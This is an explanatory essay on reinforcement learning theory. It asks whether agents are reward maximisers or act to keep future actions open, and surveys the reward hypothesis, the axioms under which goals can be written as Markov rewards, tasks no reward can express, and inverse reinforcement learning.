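# Are agents reward maximisers, or do they keep future actions open?

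## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents can learn to act well by trial and error. An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot or an animal. Researchers express the agent's goal as a single number, the reward, which it receives after each action, and they judge its behaviour by how large the total reward is. Economists model people in much the same way, with utility in place of reward, and neuroscientists use the same approach to model how animals learn.

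A rival family of theories holds that an agent acts to stay in working order and to keep many future actions open, and that it seeks food, money or points because they help with that. Both these theories and reward-maximising ones predict that a hungry animal will look for food, but they differ on whether eating is the goal or a means of staying able to act. To judge between them, we need to know what "maximising reward" means, and the phrase covers several different claims.

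### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Sutton and Barto (2018) give an example in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. A robot collects empty drinks cans in an office, and its two states are high battery and low battery. With a high battery, it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. With a low battery, it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

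A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The reward r(s,a) is the number it receives for doing so. What the agent maximises is the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward in the series is multiplied by about 0.39. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the agent acts with no fixed end. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

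The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′. In words, a state is worth the reward the agent expects next plus the discounted worth of wherever it ends up. A terminal state, such as death, is one that the agent cannot leave and in which it has no choice of action. No reward follows it, so its value is 0. For the best possible policy, the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

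V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the reward as coming from outside the agent, even when an animal's own body computes it, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. It also holds that the reward should be given only for achieving the end, not for the means. A chess program should be rewarded for winning rather than for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In this framework, whoever specifies the reward decides what is an end and what is a means. The can-collecting robot, for example, is rewarded for collecting cans, and a charged battery is only a means to that end.

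### Why reward alone gives no reason to vary

An MDP with known probabilities and a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that assigns a single action to each state, with no randomness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the basic results that the field gains by adopting the model. Jamieson, in lecture notes from the University of Washington, states a version of the theorem in which one such policy is best from every starting state, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, give a formalised proof. Randomising between two actions cannot improve on the better one, because the agent gets a weighted average of their values, and an average cannot exceed the larger value.

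The theorem allows random behaviour. If two actions tie for best, any mixture of them is also optimal. An agent that does not yet know the probabilities has reason to experiment, and one that faces adaptive opponents may need to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors. But where none of this applies, an agent has no reward-based reason to vary its behaviour. If an animal varies its route through familiar ground to a steady supply of food, anyone who wants to call it a reward maximiser has to find a tie between routes, something left to learn, an opponent, or a reward other than the food.

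Variety has a standard measure, entropy, which several of the rival theories use. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a coin with two heads has none. (With natural logarithms the fair coin comes to ln 2, or about 0.69, in units called nats.)

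Entropy measures uncertainty, whatever its source. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the entropy left in Y once X is known. Suppose an agent puts a coin on a table, choosing heads or tails with equal probability. The coin's final position has an entropy of 1 bit, and anyone who knows the choice knows the position, so choice and position share 1 bit. Now suppose the agent instead has two buttons, each of which tosses the coin. The final position still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the choice of button carries no information about it, so the mutual information is 0. An agent can therefore have a very uncertain future and no control over it. If the agent places the coin by hand but it slips to the wrong side one time in ten, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

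### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

The working assumption of reinforcement learning is the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, gave the hypothesis its usual form, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) date to 2004 in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The hypothesis concerns what one can write down as a reward and does not predict what any particular animal or machine will do.

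Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, including Sutton, went further in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as parsing sentences for language, recognising objects for perception, or reaching an equilibrium among players for social intelligence. The paper suggested instead that maximising a single simple reward in a complex enough world already requires all of these abilities.

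Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or the absence of hunger. To keep hunger down over time, the squirrel needs perception to tell good nuts from bad and motor control to handle them. It must also plan where to hide the nuts and remember where it hid them. Because other squirrels steal, it needs enough social intelligence to bluff about its hiding places. Nobody has to add any of these abilities as a separate goal. In this account, the abilities arise mainly from the demands of the environment, and the reward can be almost trivial. Silver and colleagues suggest that even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected might drive an agent to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company that gathers pebbles. They also claim that reward better explains why an animal has an ability. An objective such as "classify crocodiles correctly" doesn't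 explain why an animal can recognise crocodiles, whereas the need to avoid being eaten does.

They also conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error to maximise reward would come to show general intelligence if its environment were rich enough. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new opening sequences while learning Go. Its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. They offer no theoretical guarantee, and a board game has an undisputed score, unlike most situations in life.

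*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that intelligence involves maximising reward and does not challenge the priority of reward, but it denies that the reward can be a single number. The paper argues that even if evolution selects only for reproductive success, the animals it produces have to deal with hunger, thirst, pain and social attachment, which differ in urgency. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days.

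Silver and colleagues say that maximising survival time, freedom from pain or reproductive success would produce much the same abilities in a squirrel as maximising satiation. If so, the squirrel's abilities are poor evidence that any one of these is its real aim. They are equally poor evidence against its aim being to keep its options open, since an agent with that aim would also need nuts.

### Three claims under one name

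"Agents maximise reward" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The expressive claim, known as Sutton's hypothesis, is that any goal can be written as a reward. Bowling and colleagues show that it holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. Skalse and Abate reject it in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, where they prove that some tasks, such as risk-averse ones, cannot be captured by any fixed reward of the standard kind.

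The descriptive claim is that treating a creature as a reward maximiser predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. This claim is empirical, and it has content only if the observer names the reward beforehand. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, one can encode any behaviour by choosing a reward to induce it. They intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger, namely that abilities arise from simple rewards that nobody tailored to those abilities.

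The mechanistic claim is that something inside the agent represents reward, and that the agent picks actions for their expected effect on reward. *Reward is enough* does not make this claim; it describes its main hypothesis as "agnostic to the nature of the agent". Two squirrels might bury the same nuts in the same places, one because it forecasts its winter hunger and plans to reduce it, the other because shortening days trigger an inherited routine. An observer who only counts nuts could not tell them apart. If the nuts stopped satisfying hunger, and the squirrels had a chance to find this out, the planner would stop burying them and the other would carry on.

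The mechanistic claim can also be true while the descriptive claim is false. A program may explicitly compute expected reward before every move, yet plan so badly that "it will do whatever earns the most reward" is useless as a prediction.

### The rival claim

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, drop reward as the goal and propose that agents act to occupy as wide a range of future actions and states as they can over the long run. Food matters because it supplies the energy to keep moving, and survival matters because a dead agent can take no further actions. They also argue that rewards are often arbitrary. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner could reward the weight of dust collected, its volume, or the energy saved, and the task itself doesn't determine which. On this view, rewards are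 a means of enlarging or protecting future action-space, the set of action sequences and resulting states that remain open to an agent.

The agent in this theory still maximises a number. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a reward extrinsic if it is a fixed function of state and action, like the robot's 1 per can, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's policy or on the transition probabilities. The quantity their agent maximises, a discounted sum of entropies along its future path, is intrinsic. The theorem about deterministic policies assumes an extrinsic reward, so it does not apply here. An agent that gains by being unpredictable can lose by settling on one action.

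### Three doors

As an example, an agent in a small MDP with γ = 0.9 stands in a hallway with three doors. The first is an exit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The second leads to a locked cell, where the agent remains for ever and its only action is to stay put. The third leads to a room with two cells, where the agent can for ever choose at each step to stay in its current cell or switch to the other.

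Suppose first that only the exit gives a reward. Going through it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The other two doors let the agent continue forever, but without reward, so each is worth 0. The agent therefore takes the exit and gives up no reward by doing so.

If the agent instead receives 1 for every step that leaves it alive and nothing for the exit, the Bellman equation for the cell is V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10. In the room, staying and switching both give a reward of 1 and lead to a cell of equal value, so the equation and its solution are the same.

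| Door | What follows | Worth if only the exit pays 1 | Worth if each step alive pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Cell | One action, for ever | 0 | 10 |
| Room | Two actions at every step, for ever | 0 | 10 |

The agent now avoids the exit, but it has no preference between the cell and the room, because the number of actions available to it does not affect the return. In the room it can stay in one place forever, switch at every step or toss a coin each time, and the return is 10 in every case.

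If the exit gives a reward of 1 and each step alive gives a smaller reward c, staying alive is worth 10c, so the agent takes the exit whenever c is below 0.1. A designer can also make the agent choose the room, by giving a reward of 1 for each step alive in the cell and 1.1 for each step alive in the room. The room is then worth 11 and the cell 10. The agent would choose the room because of the extra 0.1 per step, and would do so even if the room offered only one action.

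## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be written as a reward. If it fails for some goal, an agent pursuing that goal is not maximising reward in the standard sense, however sensibly it behaves. Researchers now know fairly precisely when the hypothesis is true. This depends on which preferences count as goals and how much of the past the reward can take into account.

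### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as those in an hour of a robot's operation. Because the world and the agent may both behave randomly, the preferences compare lotteries, which give each history a probability. A policy in an environment produces one lottery for each length of time. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, its lottery is always at least as good. The preferences don't depend on the environment, which only limits which histories can happen.

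The theorem needs five axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced four of them in the 1940s, in their theory of expected utility.

Completeness requires an agent to compare every pair of lotteries and find either that one is better or that the two are equally good. A woman choosing between becoming a judge and becoming a musician may find neither. This differs from indifference, because an extra £100 a year for being a judge probably wouldn't decide the matter for her, whereas it would if she thought the two careers exactly equal.

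Transitivity rules out cycles in preferences, but a committee that sets a robot's goal by majority vote can produce one. Suppose three members rank three tasks in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No assignment of numbers to the tasks can match those votes.

Independence requires that if A is better than B, a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is better than one that gives B with that probability and C otherwise. A goal that includes a limit on an average can break this axiom. Suppose a courier robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while causing no more than one accident a year on average. Driving slowly delivers 4,000 parcels a year with one accident, driving fast delivers 10,000 with two, and staying parked delivers none with no accidents. Slow is better than fast, because fast breaks the limit. But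 if a coin toss decides each year whether the robot works or stays parked, the slow robot averages 2,000 parcels and half an accident a year, and the fast one averages 5,000 parcels and one accident. Both are within the limit, so fast is now better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained MDPs, which cap the expected total of some second quantity, can fall outside the hypothesis.

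Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Strict priorities violate this. For example, a hospital robot that puts patients' safety strictly before speed should prefer delivering a medicine in 10 minutes to delivering it in 20, and should prefer either to a patient's death. Quick delivery with any chance of a death is worse than slow delivery, and quick delivery with no chance of a death is better, so no probability of death makes the two equally good.

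Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if some utility function u gives each history a number such that better lotteries have higher expected utility. One can then define a reward straight away, as the amount by which the latest step raised the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each of them may depend on everything that has happened since the start, whereas a Markov reward depends only on the latest step. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the history A with the step t placed in front of it. For every step t there must be a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries for any A and B:

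- t·A with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A

With γ(t) = 1 this means that if A and B are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them has the extra step in front. In terms of utility, the axiom amounts to u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], so that an extra step at the start shrinks the difference between two futures by a fixed factor. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and call the utility of the single step r(t). The result is

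u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

which is the discounted return, written one step at a time. The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this form represent them.

The goal "deliver exactly one cup of coffee" violates temporal γ-indifference. Let t be the delivery of one cup, A the delivery of another, and B no delivery. The first lottery then always fails, because it gives two cups or none, while the second always succeeds, because it gives one cup either way. No value of γ(t) can make them equally good. A Markov reward function that rewards delivering a cup of coffee also rewards delivering the next one, because it doesn't depend on earlier deliveries.

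Two earlier papers reached similar results. In 2019, Silviu Pitis added three axioms to the original four and argued that the discount should be allowed to vary with state and action, because a constant discount can't capture every preference that seems rational. In 2022, Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh used a simpler "memoryless" axiom, under which placing the same step in front of two futures never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that this axiom is equivalent to their own if the discount may exceed 1. A stronger axiom from the same 2022 paper, additivity, corresponds to a discount of exactly 1.

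*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that all three results allow the discount to vary from step to step. The standard return uses a single constant discount, γ, so the standard model may not be able to express a goal that satisfies the five axioms.

People often violate the axioms. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both, so under the independence axiom anyone who prefers the sure $1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. Bowling and colleagues reply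 that the expression of a goal is distinct from the behaviour of whoever pursues it, and that people can pursue rational goals badly. This is a good reply if the chooser would want to correct the inconsistency once she saw it. If she values certainty for its own sake and stands by both choices, the violation is part of her goal.

The theorem also rests on assumptions about what it means for a reward to match a preference. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats these assumptions as separate axioms, which connect policies with outcomes and values with preferences, and leaves alternatives to future work. Different axioms might change which goals can be written as rewards.

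### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from a fixed environment rather than from preferences over all possible histories. A designer, Alice, has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through a reward alone. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse (which may leave some pairs unranked), or an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all tie for the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. The paper proves that each form includes some tasks that no reward can express.

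A simple version of its main example has two rooms, red and blue, each with two buttons. The agent starts in the red room and alternates between the rooms whatever it does. Its task is to press button 1 in exactly one of them. Over the first two steps, the four possible policies earn the following, and the pattern then repeats:

| Button in red, button in blue | Acceptable | Return over two steps |
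|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Yes | r(red, 1) + γ r(blue, 2) |
| 2, 1 | Yes | r(red, 2) + γ r(blue, 1) |
| 1, 1 | No | r(red, 1) + γ r(blue, 1) |
| 2, 2 | No | r(red, 2) + γ r(blue, 2) |

Whatever rewards Alice chooses, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so she can't make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. The task violates temporal γ-indifference because the better button in the blue room depends on which one the agent pressed in the red room.

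The same difficulty affects more natural tasks. On a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" when all four directions are equally acceptable. In another of the paper's counterexamples, Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but the example is less convincing because both policies lead to identical histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such a preference from the start.

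Alice can require less by letting acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each is worth more than every unacceptable one. Suppose that in the two rooms she forbids only pressing button 2 both times. A reward of 1 for button 1 and 0 for button 2 then works, since every policy but the forbidden one earns something. If she also requires the three acceptable policies to tie, no reward works, because the two buttons would have to earn the same in each room and the forbidden policy would then tie as well.

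Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a reward when one exists. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weight on each state and action is the expected discounted number of times the policy uses it. These weights don't depend on the rewards, so the demands of the task become linear equations and inequalities with the rewards as unknowns. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

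1. It computes the weights for every acceptable policy and for every unacceptable "neighbour", a policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. It requires all the acceptable policies to have the same value and every neighbour to fall short of it by at least some margin.
3. It uses linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to make the margin as large as possible. If the largest margin is above zero, it returns the rewards, and otherwise it reports that none exist.

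We only need to check the neighbours, because we can turn any policy into the best one by improving its choice in one state at a time, and a series of improvements that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour to reach the acceptable set. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem if rewards can take any value. If rewards must come from a finite list, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

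The paper then estimates how often a reward exists for a given set of acceptable policies. For each setting, it tests 200 random sets in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward, and the share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because people's goals aren't arbitrary like these sets, the results don't show how often a designer would have a goal that no reward can express.

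In another experiment, a standard learning algorithm trained in a small grid world with a goal square and a fire. When its reward came from the linear program, it quickly learned one of two very cautious policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour, because that reward describes a slightly different task from the one Alice had in mind.

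Alice also needs to know which environment Bob will be in. Abel and colleagues describe a task and two environments with the same states and actions. A reward can express the task in each environment, but no single reward based on the state works in both. The task is to take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are swapped. An agent that does the task therefore ends up staying in one state in the first environment and in the other state in the second.

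### Risk, possibility and chance

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three classes of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. They derive the exact conditions under which a scalar Markov reward can express a task in each class, and find that it can't express most of these tasks.

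Bowling and colleagues give a small example of a goal that involves risk. An agent receives 0 or 1 from a coin toss, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Its goal is to maximise the average total minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the coin's result always gives a total of 1, with no variance. The second policy is better if the penalty is more than twice the variance, but it requires the agent to remember the result of the toss. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and fix it by adding the result to the state.

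This recovers the best policy but not the whole preference, because a variance penalty also breaks independence. With a penalty of four times the variance, a sure 1 is better than a sure 0. But if each is mixed half and half with a sure 0, the order reverses. The first becomes a coin toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while the second is still a sure 0 and scores 0. Penalising variance may therefore be a poor way to be cautious. A curved utility, such as the square root of the total, also produces caution and satisfies the first four axioms, but it still breaks temporal γ-indifference because each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

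Modal tasks are the most relevant to whether agents seek reward or keep future actions open. Keeping future actions available is itself a modal task, as is "Never enter a room that you cannot get out of." If the designer knows which rooms in a building the robot can't leave, a penalty for entering each of them is enough. But if someone then moves a lock from one room to another, the same penalty deters the robot from a room that is now harmless and doesn't deter it from entering the new trap. To keep expressing the goal, the reward would have to change with the transition probabilities, but an extrinsic reward by definition doesn't depend on them.

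The alternatives to Markov reward have limits too. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective and determine, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. They consider only policies that depend on the current state. Linear temporal logic, one of the 17, states a goal as a formula about time, such as "eventually leave through the exit". An agent in a hallway that goes through the exit with a chance of one in a million at each step, and otherwise waits, will eventually leave, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. An agent that never tries the exit satisfies it with probability 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for leaving gives the first agent a value of only about 0.00001 and the second a value of 0. More generally, a tiny change in a policy can only produce a tiny change in its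 discounted value, so no Markov reward can reproduce this jump from 0 to 1. But a formula is either true or false of a given history, so in a world without chance it can't rank three fixed courses of action as good, better and best, which a reward can do.

Temporal logic, long-run average rewards, reward machines, nonlinear functions of the expected return, and regularised reinforcement learning can each express some task that the other four can't. The long-run average reward isn't affected by anything that happens only at the beginning. Reward machines, which switch between several reward functions as events unfold, have a limited memory, but like Markov rewards they can't produce sudden jumps. A nonlinear function of the expected return can express the goal "succeed at least half the time, and more often is no better". Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the agent's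 action probabilities. This term can make an even mixture of two actions strictly better than either alone, which no fixed reward can do. In a known environment, the path entropy of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues has this form.

More expressive methods exist, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive ones in their ordering is practical to optimise in general. One of these combines many separate expected returns using an arbitrary function. To express everything it can, it may need a reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 400 reward functions in a world with ten states and four actions.

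### One number or several

Silver and colleagues, in *Reward is enough*, accept that agents have several objectives but hold that a single number can represent "weighted combinations" of them. Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises. Suppose an animal can visit one of three places. The first offers 10 units of food and no water, the second 10 units of water and no food, and the third 4 units of each. If the weights on food and water add up to 1, the better of the first two places always scores at least 5, while the third always scores 4. An animal that needs both every day could survive only at the third place, but no weighting selects it.

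A single-number reward can still handle this example if it isn't a weighted sum. A reward equal to the smaller of the day's food and water is 0, 0 and 4 for the three places, so the third is best. If the animal's body can store food and water for more than a day, alternating between the first two places is better, because it provides an average of 5 units of each. The reward must then depend on the animal's stores, which is allowed so long as they are part of the state. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) takes a similar approach to practical design. It puts any nonlinearity inside the reward's terms and adds them in a weighted sum, which makes the calculations feasible and the result easier to interpret.

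Vamplew and colleagues note that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, may represent the values of different goods in a common currency. They argue that this can't be a single objective because the exchange rates vary, with food counting for more when an animal is hungry and drink when it is thirsty. But a scalar reward that depends on the state of the body would vary in the same way, so the finding is only evidence against fixed weights on food and drink.

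Strict priorities are a more serious problem for the scalar view. If safety always takes priority over speed, no single number can represent the ranking when risks can be of any size. A designer can give safety an enormous weight, but the robot will still accept a small enough probability of harm to save a minute. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping the continuity axiom leads to utilities with several components, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for MDPs in which some objectives take strict priority over others. Whether people have such priorities is less clear, since hospitals accept very small risks to save minutes even when they say safety comes first.

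Vamplew and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that an agent that receives separate signals for food and water can learn about both, and can adapt at once if their relative importance changes. An agent that receives only the total has to learn again from the new totals. They concede that an agent with a scalar reward could in principle develop separate internal signals, much as evolution produced animals with separate drives, but they think it is easier to build them in from the start.

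Choosing between options scored on several numbers still requires a rule for trading those numbers off, and a rule that ranks every option in line with the first four axioms can be expressed as a single utility. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question whether a complete ranking is always appropriate. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that there may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Similarly, a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. A reward, however, compares every pair of histories. If Alice ranks only some pairs, a reward may agree with her on all of them, but it will also rank the pairs on which she had no view. Bob may then do exactly what she asked even though the reward misdescribes what she wanted. *Three Dogmas* recommends that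 researchers learn what the five axioms exclude and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but it doesn't propose abandoning reward.

### Putting the past into the state

Defenders of the hypothesis usually answer many of these counterexamples by enlarging the state. The coffee robot needs one extra bit to record whether it has already delivered a cup. The agent in the two rooms needs to remember the last button it pressed, and the agent on the grid needs to remember its first direction. With these additions, a Markov reward can express all three tasks. An agent can also carry a small machine that updates such a memory as it acts, and Bowling and colleagues suggest that a variant of their axiom would cover the preferences this allows.

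At the extreme, the state is the entire history, and any goal that satisfies the first four axioms can then be written as a reward, namely the change in utility at each step. But this requires a huge number of states. With ten possible observations and four actions, there are 40 combinations at each step, so ten steps give 40¹⁰ histories, or about 10 quadrillion. An agent that treats each history as a separate state never visits the same state twice in a lifetime, so it can't learn from repeated experience what to do there. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

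Reward also loses much of its ordinary meaning when it is defined over whole histories. Economists and biologists use the word for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of a solar panel or the benefit of a trait, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives this as one reason to study Markov rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* observes that reward has historically had less to do with how much it can express than with the computations it makes possible. The Bellman equation is useful because a few states recur, and a reward over whole histories loses that advantage. Allowing such rewards also nearly lets an observer fit a reward to anything an agent does.

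The reply is a good one, though, when a small memory is enough, as it often is. A robot that keeps track of whether it has delivered the coffee can still be a reward maximiser. Enlarging the state can even deal with the moving lock, if the state records which doors open and the reward depends on that record. But the designer then has to describe in advance every way the building might change, and the reward function has to calculate what the robot could still do.

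But adding memory can't make a goal expressible as a reward if the goal breaks one of the first four axioms. Suppose the courier robot, which is limited to one accident a year on average, causes two in a year of driving fast, and a lottery decides each January whether it works or stays parked that year. If it has an even chance of working, it may drive fast whenever it works. If it has a nine in ten chance, driving fast every working year would cause 1.8 accidents a year on average, so it may not do that. The robot's history on a working day in March can be the same in both cases, but whether it may drive fast that day depends on how likely it was to have been parked instead.

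## If any behaviour fits some reward, what does the reward explain?

A designer starts with a goal and looks for a reward that expresses it. Someone watching an animal has to infer a reward from its behaviour, which is difficult because too many rewards fit, including some that would fit anything the animal did.

### Two rewards that fit any behaviour

If an agent acts forever and receives the same reward c at every step, every policy has a return of c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal.

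Take any deterministic policy π, and let the reward be 1 when the agent does what π does and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. An agent that departs from π loses a reward it can't make up later, so π is the only optimal policy.

This proof needs a small correction when there are terminal states. In the three-door example, let π be the policy of taking the exit. A reward of 1 for following π makes the exit worth 1, but it makes the cell worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the agent then earns 1 per step for staying there. We can fix this by giving 0 for following π and −1 for deviating from it. The exit is then worth 0 and each of the other doors −1. The constant reward in the first proof must also be 0 if the agent can die, since a positive reward would make staying alive worth more than dying.

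A man who walks into the same wall every morning therefore perfectly maximises some reward. But this reward only restates his behaviour, and we have to know what he does before we can write it down. Random behaviour is a partial exception, because a fixed reward can make a random mixture of actions optimal only if other mixtures of those actions are equally good.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

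Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover an agent's reward from what it does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, every action available in a state earns the same immediate reward, so only the next state matters. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every state s and action a,

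Σₛ′ p(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where V is the value of each state under π. In other words, the policy's action must lead to a state worth at least as much, on average, as the state any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the Bellman equation. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes such solutions as "just silly". To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell look for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule, but it's the researcher's rule, and the agent's behaviour doesn't show that it is right.

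Observing an animal in new settings can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose an animal in a row of five squares always walks to the fifth and stays there. Perhaps only the fifth square is rewarding, or perhaps each square is more rewarding than the last. If we wall off the fifth square, the animal will go to the fourth if rewards increase along the row, but will have no reason to prefer any of the remaining squares if only the fifth was rewarding. Doubling every reward would still not change what the animal does, but this remaining ambiguity is harmless because the animal's preferences stay the same.

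All of this assumes that the animal chooses optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out how much of it is due to the reward and how much to the planner.

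Any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner could be one that produces that policy whatever the reward. A woman who wins most of her chess games may want to win and play well, or she may want to lose and always choose the move least likely to make her lose. Watching her play more tournaments won't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same moves.

We might expect simplicity to settle the matter, since the second description seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

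1. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can generate it, by applying the planner to the reward. So the pair can't be much simpler than the policy.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy. Another combines the reward for doing what the policy does with a planner that takes whatever pays most at once.
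3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing to the length. So a reasonable account of what someone wants is about as simple as its exact opposite.

The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short, and one could devise a language in which they aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones. One argument concerns anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their wants and biases would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and behaviour alone doesn't show how much of what they would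 pay is due to wanting the item and how much is due to the bias.

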